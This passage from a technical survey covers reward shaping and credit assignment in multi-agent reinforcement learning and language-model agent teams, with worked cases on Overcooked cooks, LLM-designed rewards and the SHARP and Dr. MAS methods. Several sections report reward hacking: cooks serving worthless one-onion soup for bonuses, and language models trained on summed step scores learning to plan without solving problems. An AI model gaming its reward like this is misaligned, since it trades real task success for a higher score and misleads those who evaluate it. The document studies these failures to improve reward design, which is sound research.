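| Flat | Flat | The agents are not learning, or have settled |
| Rising | Flat | An early stage of learning, or exploitation |
| Rising | Falling | Probably exploitation |
| Falling | Rising | The agents are outgrowing the bonus |

### Exploitation or an early stage?

A shaped return that rises while G stays flat is the hardest pattern to interpret. In Liu and colleagues' soccer experiment, players first crowded around the ball and learned to pass to each other only much later. Someone who stopped the experiment early might have concluded that the bonus for approaching the ball had made training fail. But training kept reducing the bonus's weight based on match results, so the experiment does not suggest that players would stop crowding the ball if the weight were fixed.

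To find out without training for longer, the designer can write a simple policy that does the task properly, even if clumsily, and calculate its shaped return. If the agents' current behaviour earns more, the reward favours the wrong behaviour and further training will not help. In the earlier loop example, circling earns more than reaching the goal when γ is 0.99, so an agent that circles is exploiting the reward. When γ is 0.9, reaching the goal earns more, so an agent that still circles has not finished learning.

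For a team, the designer should also switch one agent at a time to the better policy. If every such switch lowers that agent's reward, as it does for the three lights on a 60-second cycle, agents that learn separately may never reach the better policy, even though it yields more reward when all of them follow it.

Designers can also copy the team partway through training, then continue training one copy with the bonus and the other without it. If G rises without the bonus and stays flat with it, the bonus was keeping the team from improving.

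### Fading a bonus out

Once a bonus is no longer needed, the designer can phase it out by multiplying it by a weight that falls from 1 to 0. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) does this in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Agents earn bonuses for actions such as picking up ingredients and adding them to pots, while the real reward comes from delivering dishes. The weight falls linearly over all 60 million steps of training, so the agents spend almost no time learning from the real reward alone.

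A bonus can become harmless well before its weight reaches zero. In the loop example with γ = 0.99, circling stops being worthwhile when the bonus falls from 1 to 0.71, which is 29 percent of the way through a linear fade. The agent still has to learn that the goal is now the better choice, and it may keep circling if the designer has already cut random exploration.

Fading the bonus works best when the agents have learned a skill from it that G also rewards, and when they already earn G often enough to keep learning from G alone. If the bonus disappears before their first success, their reward is always zero again.

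In a team, the speed of the fade can decide which equilibrium the agents reach. In Devlin and Kudenko's coordination game, a constant plain bonus led agents to choose mismatched actions on the risky branch. Suppose a designer multiplied that bonus by a falling weight w:

- matching earns 10 + 10w
- mismatching earns −10 + 40w
- the safe branch earns 9.

Mismatching is best until w drops to 0.67. Below that, either agent gains by switching to match the other. Below 0.475, mismatching is worse than taking the safe branch. Between these two values, the misleading bonus still keeps the agents on the risky branch, where they now have a reason to match. If they learn to match before w drops below 0.475, they will keep doing so after the bonus is gone.

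If the agents don't learn to match in time, for example because both keep switching at once, the first agent will start to prefer the safe branch. Taking the safe branch is an equilibrium under G, so fading out the rest of the bonus gives the agents no reason to leave it. Fading the bonus over 100,000 episodes gives them about 19,000 episodes to learn to match, while fading it over 1,000 gives them about 190.

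### Changing the bonus in response to new information

Bahrpeyma's review calls shaping *dynamic* if the rule for an added bonus changes during training as new information comes in. A faded bonus counts, as does a novelty bonus that shrinks as places become familiar. A fixed potential does not count, even though the agent's bonus changes as it moves between states.

The review separates methods that add a bonus to the task reward from those that replace the reward, redistribute it, or keep it unchanged and guide learning another way. COMA, for instance, keeps the task reward and changes how the policy learns from it. The proofs for potential-based shaping apply directly only to added bonuses.

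Even a potential-based bonus can lose its guarantee if the designer fades it in the obvious way. Suppose there is no discounting and an agent enters a state with potential 10 while the weight is 1, earning 10. If the weight has dropped to 0.5 when it leaves, it pays back only 5 and keeps the rest. The weight therefore has to go inside the potential:

F = γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s)

Here w is the weight when the agent enters s, and w′ is the weight when it enters s′. The agent now gives back the full 10.

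The mistake hardly matters if the weight fades slowly. With a potential of 10 and a fade over 60 million steps, the error is less than a millionth per step. The mistake matters more if the weight changes abruptly.

A designer can also let the training process set the weights. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, give a single agent the reward

r(s, a) + z(s, a) f(s, a)

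where r is the true reward, f is the designer's bonus and z is a learned weight for each state and action. The policy trains on the sum, while a second process adjusts z to raise the true reward. Since z can be negative, it can turn a harmful bonus into a useful one. In tests with deliberately harmful bonuses, the agents still learned good policies.

The difficult part is working out how a change in z will affect the policy. One of Hu and colleagues' solutions feeds the weights into the policy as an extra input. Another traces their effect through the latest policy update, and a third tracks it through all past updates.

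The method needs some true reward. In a tightly coupled task where G is always zero, no change in z appears better than any other. For the reviewed methods that adjust an added bonus by measured performance, Bahrpeyma found no proof that the best policies stay the same, though the review doesn't claim that such a proof is impossible.

### Changing rewards and stored experience

Many algorithms store past experience and learn from it repeatedly, so the stored rewards become out of date when the bonus changes. Keddouri and colleagues tested this with a small language model that turned written instructions into weights for five features, such as how well a team covers its landmarks. The weighted sum of these features served as the potential. The agents learned with QMIX, which combines their separate value estimates into one for the team. The memory of past experience held 5,000 episodes.

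| Task | No shaping | New weights every episode | Weights frozen in phases | Smoothed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering three landmarks | 74.4% | 15.2% | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| Collecting food together | 0.1% | 95.0% | Over 94% | 95.9% |
| Small StarCraft battle | 98.8% | 96.4% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The figures are average success rates over five runs. Smoothing moved the weights only a fifth of the way toward each new answer from the language model.

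Keddouri and colleagues suggest that constant changes harm a team most when it is already fairly competent, though they tested only one task at each level of competence. They blame the collapse in the landmark task partly on bonuses that no longer cancel. But the weights changed only between episodes, so the bonuses within an episode should still have cancelled. The mixture of old and new rewards in the memory is a more likely cause. Even that may not explain the whole collapse, because the bonuses were only about 5 percent as large as the task reward. With a simpler algorithm, VDN, success fell only from 80.0 to 75.2 percent.

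A designer can avoid mixing rewards computed with different weights by storing the task reward and the unweighted bonus separately, then applying the current weight whenever the algorithm reuses an experience. Changing the weight slowly is still safer, because each change moves the learner's target.

Changing the reward late in training may be especially risky. Keddouri and colleagues took a trained team that covered the landmarks in 80 percent of episodes and trained it for another 5,000 episodes with new fixed reward weights. Success fell to 0.5 percent or less with each of the three sets of weights they tried. They did not report a control that resumed training with the old weights, so restarting training may itself have caused some of the drop. A designer who plans to withdraw a bonus late should first test the change on a copy of the trained team.

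### When G is costly or wrong

The sampling test needs two values of G for every comparison. A thousand comparisons are easy in a simulator, but they would take more than five years if each value required a day of real traffic. With only 20 comparisons, even perfect agreement is weak evidence, since the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 14 percent. Real traffic also varies from day to day, so a single pair of measurements may rank the two values of G in the wrong order.

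The designer can save the real measurements for the cases where the shaped reward rises most and use a simulator or a learned estimate for the rest. However, an estimate can have the same errors as the shaped reward. If both leave out cars that queue beyond the last junction, comparing them will not reveal the error.

Comparing the shaped reward with G cannot reveal a mistake in G itself. If G counts only cars on the main street, a shaped reward that teaches agents to keep the side streets on red can pass the sampling test, contain no loops and rise with G throughout training. Choosing policies by G would then select the worst ones for drivers on the side streets. The designer can discover this problem only from information not included in G, such as the longest recorded wait on a side street, a recording of the junctions, or complaints from drivers.

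## A worked case: two simulated cooks who served worthless soup

In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor trained two simulated cooks with a sound system reward, but the cooks' bonuses led them to serve soup that earned nothing. Urgun and Gungor then had a language model repair the bonuses, and separately tested how much it mattered which cook received them.

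### The kitchen and its bonuses

The cooks work in Overcooked-AI. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced this environment to study how well people and trained agents cooperate. To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 steps, pour the soup into a dish and take it to the serving counter. Each valid soup earns the team 20 points, and nothing else counts toward G.

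In the Forced Coordination layout, a counter that neither cook can cross divides the kitchen. One side has the onions and the dishes, and the other has the pots and the place to serve. The cook on the first side, the supplier, has to pass everything over the counter to the cook on the other side, the chef. A valid soup takes four passes, one for each of three onions and one for a dish. Agents that start by acting at random rarely manage all of that, and teams that Urgun and Gungor trained on the delivery reward alone scored 0.

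The game therefore comes with bonuses for the steps along the way:

- 3 for putting an ingredient in a pot
- 3 for picking up a dish when the team needs one
- 5 for picking up a cooked soup.

Each bonus goes only to the cook that performs the action. Carroll and colleagues faded their bonuses to zero during training, while Urgun and Gungor kept theirs at full strength. The usual reason for fading bonuses, given in *CooT* (2025), is that agents that still depend on them may do badly in testing, when the bonuses are missing.

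### One-onion soup

In 150 test episodes, teams trained with the built-in bonuses delivered 407 soups. All 407 were invalid, and 386 of them held a single onion.

This version of the game lets the chef start cooking before the pot has three onions in it, and the bonus of 5 for collecting a soup doesn't depend on what the soup contains. If every stage pays its bonus, one soup brings in:

| | Chef's bonuses | Supplier's bonuses | Delivery reward | Items passed |
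|---|---|---|---|---|
| One onion | 3 + 5 = 8 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Three onions | 9 + 5 = 14 | 3 | 20 | 4 |

The supplier earns 3 for the dish in both cases and nothing for onions. Until the team has delivered a valid soup, the supplier has no reason to pass a second or third onion. The chef would earn 3 for each extra onion, but it has to wait for the supplier, and it can collect the 5 sooner by cooking what it already has. Serving the worthless soup earns no bonus, but a cook can carry only one thing at a time, so serving it probably just freed the chef's hands.

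A competent team would have scored higher than these cooks on the shaped reward as well as on G. A valid soup brings the team 37 points for four passes, or 9.25 per pass, while a worthless one-onion soup brings 11 points for two, or 5.5 per pass. These cooks had settled on a short sequence that earned something early, and they had almost never received the 20 points that would have drawn them away from it.

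A designer can close the loophole directly, as in Overcooked V2, a later version of the game. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports that this version deducts 20 points for a wrong delivery and gives the 5-point bonus for picking up a correct dish. Urgun and Gungor's repair shows that closing the loophole may not be enough.

### Measuring what one action earns

To diagnose a reward, Urgun and Gungor replay a recorded state twice, once with the action in question and once with the cook staying in place. The *gap* is the first reward minus the second. A positive gap means that the reward encourages the action in that state.

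For the built-in bonuses, the gap was +5 for picking up an invalid soup, so the reward encouraged that mistake. The gap was 0 for starting to cook an incomplete soup, so the reward neither encouraged nor discouraged it. Another measurement tracks how much credit reaches the other cook. The language model that rewrites the reward receives all these figures.

The method resembles the sampling test that changes one agent's action and compares that agent's reward with G, but it compares the reward with a list of events that the designer already knows to be good or bad. This helps in a kitchen where G is nearly always zero, because changing one action would almost never change G. However, the method can find only the mistakes someone has thought to list. Because the gap covers only the immediate reward, the method would also miss an action whose benefit comes several steps later.

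An earlier version of the paper used more general statistics, including one for how unequally the bonuses fall on the two cooks:

imbalance = |chef's bonuses − supplier's bonuses| / (chef's bonuses + supplier's bonuses)

Ignoring discounting, a one-onion soup scores 5/11, or 0.45, and a valid soup scores 11/17, or 0.65, so the useful soup looks worse by this measure. Such a statistic can show that the supplier earns little, but not that the soup is worthless.

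### The repair, step by step

The language model wrote two candidate rewards in each of two rounds and could also run short training trials. Urgun and Gungor trained a new team on each candidate and chose among them by the delivery reward alone. These are the results on one random seed:

| Reward | Gap for cooking an incomplete soup | Gap for picking up an invalid soup | Return | Invalid soups per episode |
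|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in bonuses | 0.00 | +5.00 | 2.0 | 2.60 |
| Round 1: penalise both events | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Round 1: add shared credit for onions | −0.50 | +0.01 | 110.7 | 0.13 |
| Round 2: make the pickup gap negative | −0.50 | −0.01 | 111.3 | 0.07 |
| Round 2: also credit the supplier for a valid soup | −0.50 | −0.01 | 128.7 | 0.27 |

The first candidate, which many designers would try first, penalised both bad events. The invalid soups disappeared, but the cooks delivered no valid ones either, so the return fell from 2.0, or one valid soup every ten episodes, to zero. The penalties gave the chef a signal about what to avoid, but the supplier still had no early reason to pass onions.

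The second candidate gave both cooks credit when a useful onion went into the pot, and the return jumped to 110.7, between five and six soups per episode. It also slightly penalized holding a dish too early, so this run alone can't show which of the changes mattered.

In the second round, turning the pickup gap from slightly positive to slightly negative added 0.6 to the return, or one more soup in about 33 episodes. Crediting the supplier when the chef collected a valid soup added more, and Urgun and Gungor selected that version, although its cooks served a few more invalid soups than those in the other two versions. The selected reward also gave 4 for starting a valid soup and kept the 5 for collecting one. On five new seeds, it averaged 87.2, about a third below the 128.7 for which it was selected. A drop is to be expected after choosing the best of several noisy runs.

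### Who receives the credit

Urgun and Gungor's hand-made reward has the same terms as the built-in bonuses but shares them between the cooks. When an onion goes into the pot, each cook gets 1.5, instead of the chef getting 3. The loophole remains, because collecting an invalid soup still earns a bonus, but in this kitchen it did less damage than giving the supplier no credit. Teams trained on the shared reward averaged 65.6, compared with 0.4 for the built-in version, even though they served 1.2 invalid soups per episode along with more than three valid ones.

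They repeated the test on the repaired reward, which gives the chef 4.5 and the supplier 1.5 for an onion in the pot. The altered version gives all 6 to the chef. The other terms stayed the same, except for scaling to keep each cook's bonus within its limits. They replayed 120,000 recorded steps and confirmed that the team's total was the same under both versions.

| Reward | Credit shared | Credit to the acting cook only | 95% interval for the drop |
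|---|---|---|---|
| Same terms as the built-in bonuses | 65.6 | 0.4 | 40.9 to 91.6 |
| Repaired reward | about 68 | 0.4 | 52.5 to 83.6 |

The return fell in every seed. With the repaired reward, the number of useful onions going into pots dropped from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode.

Passing onions was still in the supplier's interest, because a valid soup earned the team 20 points and brought the supplier its own credit. But those rewards came only after three onions, the cooking time and a dish, and a supplier that was still learning hardly ever got that far. The reward of 1.5 came as soon as the chef used an onion, so it worked like a stepping-stone reward.

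OpenAI Five's "team spirit" formula, with a weight of 0.5, also gives the split of 4.5 and 1.5. The chef's own reward is 6 and the team average is 3, so the chef gets half of each, for a total of 4.5, and the supplier gets half of the average, or 1.5. With two cooks, the supplier gets a noticeable reward for each onion. In a large team, averaging would dilute that reward, so the designer would do better to credit the agents that supplied the ingredient.

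A language model can also assign the individual credit itself. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) trains a potential-based reward for each agent from a language model's rankings. In a rescue task, an agent lost reward when it did nothing special while its teammate made significant progress, which discourages idleness. The same penalty could be a problem in a kitchen, where a chef sometimes has nothing better to do than wait for a pot.

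How the shaped reward is split between the cooks doesn't affect a learner that uses a single team reward, as *Avalon-M1* does. An onion adds 6 to the team's total whether the cooks get 4.5 and 1.5 or 6 and 0.

### Foragers drawn to the nearest food

Urgun and Gungor's third task was Level-Based Foraging, in which two agents collect food that they may have to pick up together. Their hand-made reward gave an agent credit for approaching the food nearest to it. An agent received 0.056 on average for steps where this took the team away from its common target, almost twice the 0.031 it received for progress toward that target.

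The repaired reward changed these figures to −0.010 and +0.086. Teams trained on it collected all the food in 75 percent of episodes, compared with 43 percent for the hand-made reward and 46 percent for the task reward alone. The hand-made reward sped up early learning, so a designer who looked only at the start of the learning curve would have preferred it to no shaping. Local rewards had worked well for Balch's foraging robots, but here an agent that heads for its nearest food may arrive at something it can't lift alone.

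### The comparison with Eureka

The best-known method for having a language model write rewards comes from Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*. It works in a loop:

1. The language model reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, then writes a batch of reward functions as code.
2. The system trains a policy on each one and scores it with the task's own measure of success.
3. The model receives the best reward, its score, and a record of how each component changed during training.
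4. It writes a new batch based on that feedback.

Over 29 simulated robot tasks, these rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 percent. On one set of tasks, leaving out the record of the separate reward components lowered the average score by 28.6 percent. In the kitchen, such a record would show a sizable bonus for collecting soup and a delivery reward of zero. That would be a useful warning, but it would not show that the soup contained only one onion or that the supplier received no reward.

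Urgun and Gungor compared their method with a search on Eureka's pattern and with the same language-model agent without the gap measurements. The scores are averages over five new seeds:

| Source of the reward | Forced Coordination | Second kitchen | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.704 |
| Hand-made | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.664 |
| Eureka-style search | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.742 |
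| Language-model agent, no measurements | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.747 |
| Language-model agent with measurements | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.882 |

The training budgets were equal. The Eureka-style search trained six candidates in full, and each agent trained four in full and up to eight for a quarter of the time. But Ma and colleagues tried 400 candidates per task, in five searches of five rounds with 16 candidates each, so six candidates are a small test of their method. In Forced Coordination, the Eureka-style search also started from the hand-made reward, which shared credit, while the two agents started from the built-in bonuses. That should have been an advantage, but the reward it found did only as well as the one it started from. In the second kitchen, the search improved on the hand-made reward by 77 percent.

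### How firm the results are

In Forced Coordination, the repaired reward beat the hand-made one by 21.6 on average, but the 95 percent interval runs from −8.8 to 50.3, so the true gain could be zero. The intervals for its gains over the Eureka-style search (2.5 to 41.7) and over the agent without measurements (5.9 to 93.9) just exclude zero, but bootstrap intervals from five seeds tend to be too narrow. Changing the seeds alone lowered the repaired reward's average from 87.2 in the main comparison to about 68 in the credit test, a drop almost as large as its lead over the hand-made reward.

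Longer training narrowed the differences. With twice the budget, the repaired reward reached 168.0 and the Eureka-style reward 163.1, and the intervals for all three differences then included zero. There is stronger evidence that the repaired reward sped up learning. Averaged over the whole longer run, it scored 12.6 more than the Eureka-style reward, with an interval from 4.8 to 18.5.

Urgun and Gungor ran each search only once. The five seeds show how much training varies under one reward, but not how much the quality of the language model's reward would vary between searches. If repeated, the search without the measurements might have found shared credit by luck, or the search with them might have missed it. In the second kitchen, the agent without measurements added terms for valid and invalid cooking on its own and finished only 8 points behind.

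The credit experiment is much stronger, since nearly the whole return disappeared in every seed and with two different rewards. It still covers only two agents in a kitchen where neither can make soup alone. Urgun's follow-up in *GARDEN* (2026) suggests the collapse isn't universal. Its teams did deliver soup in the same layout, with the same bonuses of 3, 3 and 5 going to the acting cook, but in a different simulator. The rules of that simulator or the learner's settings may explain the difference.

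### Letting the language model investigate

*GARDEN* also drops the hand-made measurements. The language model can read the simulator's code, inspect recorded episodes and write its own analyses. In one kitchen, it found that the second pot had stayed empty through eight recorded episodes. It wrote a reward that accounted for which ingredients the team needed and shared some of the credit, and deliveries in the recorded episodes rose from nine to twelve.

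In a combat task with five units against six, Urgun reports that units trained on the model's first draft of the reward won 22 of 256 battles. The model looked at missed chances to fire, removed the penalties for each unit's own death, kept a shared reward for preserving the team and revised several other terms. Units trained on the new draft won 238. Penalties for individual deaths could plausibly make units too cautious, which would fit the kitchen result, but the model changed too much at once to be sure that removing them caused the improvement.

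Urgun then froze each finished reward and used it to train new teams in settings that the model had not seen. In Forced Coordination, the return was 58 percent higher than with the built-in bonuses. In two larger combat scenarios, the average win rate was 89.9 percent, compared with 79.2 percent for a Eureka-style search and 51.0 percent for the built-in reward. The investigation used 155 calls to the language model and the Eureka-style search used 18, so the extra computation may explain some of the advantage. Here too, Urgun ran each search once.

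Training is still the slowest part. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) estimate that a full search for robot and control tasks takes hundreds of hours, because every candidate needs its own training run. In a search they logged with 128 candidates, 79 percent never influenced a later prompt. Their method lets an agent consult every earlier candidate, including the failures. The program that trains and scores the candidates runs outside the agent's reach, so the agent can't alter its own results.

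*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a faster approach, ROSKA, which starts each new training run from a blend of the previous best policy and a random one. However, the blend could preserve a bad habit. Cooks who had learned to make one-onion soup might keep making it for a while under a corrected reward, which would make the correction look worse than it is.

All these searches need a trustworthy score to choose by. In the kitchen, the score is a count of valid soups, which is hard to dispute. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka likewise depends on a predefined performance measure. Where none exists, Ma and colleagues suggest letting people watch the behaviour and describe what is wrong with it. When they tried this with a simulated humanoid learning to run, the result was slightly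 slower than the version selected by the task's own score, but a large majority of 20 users preferred it.

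## Shaped rewards in teams of language-model agents

Researchers train teams in which the agents are language models. Typically, an *orchestrator*, or planner, divides a question into subtasks and hands them to sub-agents, or workers, which search the web or run code and report back. The orchestrator uses their reports to write a final answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. The result, usually 1 if they match and 0 if not, is the system reward G.

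We can't tell from a wrong answer alone which agent made the mistake. The orchestrator may have asked for the wrong fact or ignored a good report, or a worker may have misread a page.

### What a missing agent means in text

The agents in a team may be the same language model given different instructions. SHARP, a training method introduced in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), uses one model this way for the planner and the workers, so training one role also changes the others. In other teams, each role has its own model. The size of the team can change from one attempt to the next, because the orchestrator chooses how many workers to create.

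The designer also has to choose what counts as one action. For a single model, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or part of a word) as the action. In a team, counting a whole message or tool call as one action is often more useful. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, reports that runs with tools take from 10 to more than 100 turns and routinely reach 100,000 tokens or more.

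In the beach example, a designer could calculate the score without one agent from the formula for G. No formula gives the answer an orchestrator would have written without one worker's report, so the designer has to remove the report and have the language model write the rest again, which takes an extra run for each worker. Even then, part of any difference may be due to chance, because a language model can write different text each time. Zhang recommends repeating some runs unchanged to measure how much the results vary by chance.

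Old records can't replace these reruns. Suppose a worker searched a site whenever it was up and skipped it whenever it was down, and the team succeeded every time. If the records don't show whether the site was up, they fit both the explanation that searching helps on average and the explanation that it hurts. Zhang uses an example of this form to prove that text, actions and results alone may not show even whether an action's effect was good or bad.

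Some methods avoid reruns by having a language model estimate each agent's contribution. Among those that Zhang reviews, LLM-MCA has a model read the whole conversation and grade each agent, and QLLM has a model write a program that does the grading. These grades take little computation, but they are only predictions until someone checks them against real reruns.

### Dividing a success rate among three agents

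Suppose a planner working alone answers 20 percent of questions correctly. It answers 60 percent correctly with worker A, 40 percent with worker B, and 70 percent with both. Without the planner, the workers never produce an answer.

The *Shapley value*, which comes from cooperative game theory, is one way to divide the 70 percent. It imagines the agents joining the team one at a time, credits each with the change in the success rate when it joins, and averages over every possible order:

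| Order of joining | Planner | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, A, B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Planner, B, A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A, planner, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A, B, planner | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| B, planner, A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B, A, planner | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| **Shapley value (average)** | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| **Leave-one-out** | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

For a team of n agents, the general formula for agent m is

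φₘ = sum over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with m) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every group of agents that leaves out m, |S| is the size of the group, and v is its success rate.

The last row of the table shows each agent's difference reward, which is the full team's success rate minus the rate without that agent. These rewards add up to 1.1, more than the team's total of 0.7, because some successes need both the planner and a worker, and each gets full credit for them. Shapley values always add up to the team's total.

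Shapley values are a natural choice for dividing a prize, but not necessarily for training. Suppose worker A starts writing much longer reports. When A is the only worker, they raise the success rate from 60 to 80 percent. In the full team, they distract the planner from worker B's reports, and the rate falls from 70 to 65 percent. A's Shapley value still rises from 0.167 to 0.183, because it includes A's performance in a smaller team that the designer doesn't use. A's leave-one-out credit falls from 0.30 to 0.25, in line with the team's result.

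Leave-one-out also has a weakness when workers duplicate each other. If the planner always succeeds with either worker but never alone, removing one worker doesn't change the result, so both workers get zero credit. Their Shapley values are 0.17 each.

The Shapley value also takes far more computation than leave-one-out. For a team of ten, it needs a success rate for each of the 1,024 possible groups, while leave-one-out needs one only for the full team and the ten groups that are missing one agent. Each success rate takes many runs to estimate.

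### How SHARP rewards each agent

SHARP gives every agent a weighted sum of three rewards:

reward = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.9 × marginal credit + 0.1 × tool score

Every agent receives an accuracy reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A worker's marginal credit is the final answer's accuracy minus the accuracy of a second answer, which the planner writes after the program masks the worker's contribution. The tool score measures whether the agent's tool calls were valid.

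Although the paper describes this credit as a Shapley value, the formula is leave-one-out, since it removes one worker at a time from the full team and never tries smaller groups. (Zhang describes SHARP as sampling groups of agents, which doesn't match the formula either.)

If a valid tool call scores 1, a worker that makes only valid calls can receive four rewards:

| Final answer | Answer without this worker | Worker's reward |
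|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 1.9 |
| Right | Right | 1.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.1 |
| Wrong | Right | −0.8 |

The planner needs a different rule because there is no answer without a planner. Its credit is a constant times the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. A planner with one useful and one useless worker therefore gets half as much credit as a planner with the useful worker alone, which discourages needless delegation. However, the planner also gains credit when its own answer fails without a worker, even if it could have learned to answer the question by itself. The rover in the narrow pass had a similar incentive to make its team helpless without it. The paper reports no planner that exploited this incentive.

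Masking can also miss indirect help. Suppose the task is to find the population of an author's birthplace. Worker 1 finds the town, and the planner then asks worker 2 for its population. SHARP keeps the other agents' messages when it masks worker 1, so the planner still has worker 2's figure and can give the right answer. Worker 1 therefore gets no marginal credit, although worker 2 could not have started without the town's name. Rerunning everything after worker 1's report would fix this but require more computation.

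The paper defines the tool score inconsistently. Its equation averages the scores of an agent's tool calls, but its step-by-step algorithm adds them up. The averaged score can add at most 0.1 to the reward, whereas with the sum, ten valid but pointless calls would add 1.0, more than the 0.9 for a correct answer.

### What SHARP achieved

The researchers trained SHARP on 5,975 questions from MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked facts. They tested it on 200 other MuSiQue questions and on three question sets it had not trained on. All the systems below use the same language model, Qwen3-8B:

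| System | MuSiQue score | Average over four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and workers, no training | 38.23 | 26.34 |
| One trained agent | 45.93 | 27.89 |
| MATPO: planner and workers, shared reward only | 47.00 | 30.81 |
| SHARP | 50.76 | 32.56 |

*Who Deserves the Reward?* reports that SHARP improves on single agents by 23.66 percent and on other teams by 14.05 percent. These are relative gains over the average competitor, and some competitors had no training. SHARP leads the best competitor, MATPO, by 1.75 points. On MuSiQue the lead is 3.76 points, or between seven and eight questions out of 200. The standard error of a score near 50 percent on 200 questions is about 3.5 points, so this one test is weak evidence, though SHARP also came first on the other three test sets.

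The MuSiQue score rose from 47.00 to 47.60 when only the planner received marginal credit, to 48.00 when only the workers did, and to 50.76 when both did. The same caution about 200 questions applies to these smaller gains.

The credit calculations roughly doubled the training time, from 684 to 1,345 seconds per batch. They are needed only during training. The trained team used about 8,300 tokens per question, compared with 9,100 for a team trained without them.

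A single masked run is also a noisy measure of a worker's contribution. In the three-agent example, worker A is the team's better worker and raises the success rate from 40 to 70 percent. If the full run and the masked run succeed or fail independently, A's credit is +1 in 42 percent of attempts, 0 in 46 percent and −1 in the other 12 percent, where A appears to have hurt the team.

This makes some of the paper's other figures hard to interpret. Under SHARP, the share of worker calls that turned a wrong answer into a right one rose from 11.03 to 12.96 percent, and the share that did the opposite fell from 5.48 to 4.40 percent. Without repeated runs in which nothing changes, it isn't clear how many of either kind happened by chance. The remaining 83 percent of calls made no difference to whether the answer was right, so their marginal credit was zero and the worker learned from them mainly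 through the shared reward.

In one of the harmful cases, G itself was wrong. The question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker reported that the governor was Thomas Jefferson and that formal parties did not yet exist, and the planner answered accordingly. The expected answer was "Democratic-Republican", which the planner gave when the program masked the worker's report. The credit assignment therefore penalized this worker specifically, although it had correctly rejected a false assumption in the question. More precise credit assignment can't fix this, because the error is in G.

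### One average for very different agents

SHARP and many related methods build on GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The team attempts the same question several times, and the algorithm turns each attempt's reward R into an *advantage*:

advantage = (R − μ) / σ

where μ is the average reward of the group and σ is its standard deviation. Training makes text with a positive advantage more likely and text with a negative one less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so the successful attempts get +1.73 and the others −0.58. In the basic version, every agent that took part in an attempt gets the same advantage.

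*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) showed that this becomes unstable when agents take part in different attempts. Suppose a team calls its search agent in four of eight attempts. Only one of these succeeds, while all four attempts without a search succeed. The group's average reward is 0.625, but the search agent's average is 0.25. The search agent gets +0.77 for its success and −1.29 for each failure, so the algorithm usually pushes it away from whatever it wrote. Over many updates these pushes should largely cancel, because they have no consistent direction, but they make each update larger and noisier.

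Feng and colleagues calculated how much larger. Apart from a correction that they found to be small, the average squared size of agent k's update grows by a factor of

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

where μₖ and σₖ come only from the steps in which agent k was active. In the example the factor is 1.4. If seven attempts succeed without a search and the only attempt with one fails, it is 7.

Using μₖ and σₖ in place of μ and σ fixes this by making the factor 1. The search agent then gets +1.73 for its success and −0.58 for each failure, and these average to zero.

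Feng and colleagues tested this on a team with a search agent, an answer agent and a verifier that decides whether the team needs more evidence. When each role had its own 7-billion-parameter model, the team trained with one shared average learned to stop calling the search agent and scored 28.0 across seven sets of questions. The team trained with separate averages scored 43.8, slightly above the 42.1 of a single trained agent.

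That one collapse accounts for most of the reported 15.2 percent improvement on search tasks. Scores rose by about 5 percent on average in the other three search set-ups and by 5.6 percent in mathematics. Like the lazy agents in earlier experiments, the team that stopped using its search agent had failed to learn and was not exploiting its reward.

Separate averages can also undo the weights in a shaped reward. Suppose all eight attempts at a question succeed and would still succeed with the worker masked, but one contains an invalid tool call. Under SHARP, the worker's eight rewards differ by no more than 0.1. Dividing by their standard deviation, however, gives the attempt with the invalid call an advantage of −2.65, larger in magnitude than the −0.58 for a wrong answer in the earlier example. The weight of 0.1 limits the tool score's influence only when the other rewards vary too.

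### Exploiting the score for each step

A single final score gives little information about a long answer, so some designers train a *process reward model*, a second language model that scores each step. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) measured how models exploit these scores. They trained single models, not teams, on mathematics problems, but designers who score each message in a team must also decide how to combine the scores.

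The usual method credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. Suppose a model writes three sensible planning steps and then makes a mistake in the solution:

| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, part 1 | 0.9 | 2.5 | −0.8 |
| Plan, part 2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| Plan, part 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| Solution, part 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
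| Solution, part 2 (wrong) | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The sum rewards planning and penalises the attempt to solve the problem, including its correct first part. In the experiments, models trained this way learned to describe how they would approach a problem without solving it. Training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average score on five mathematics tests had fallen to around 30, from 39.5 before this training.

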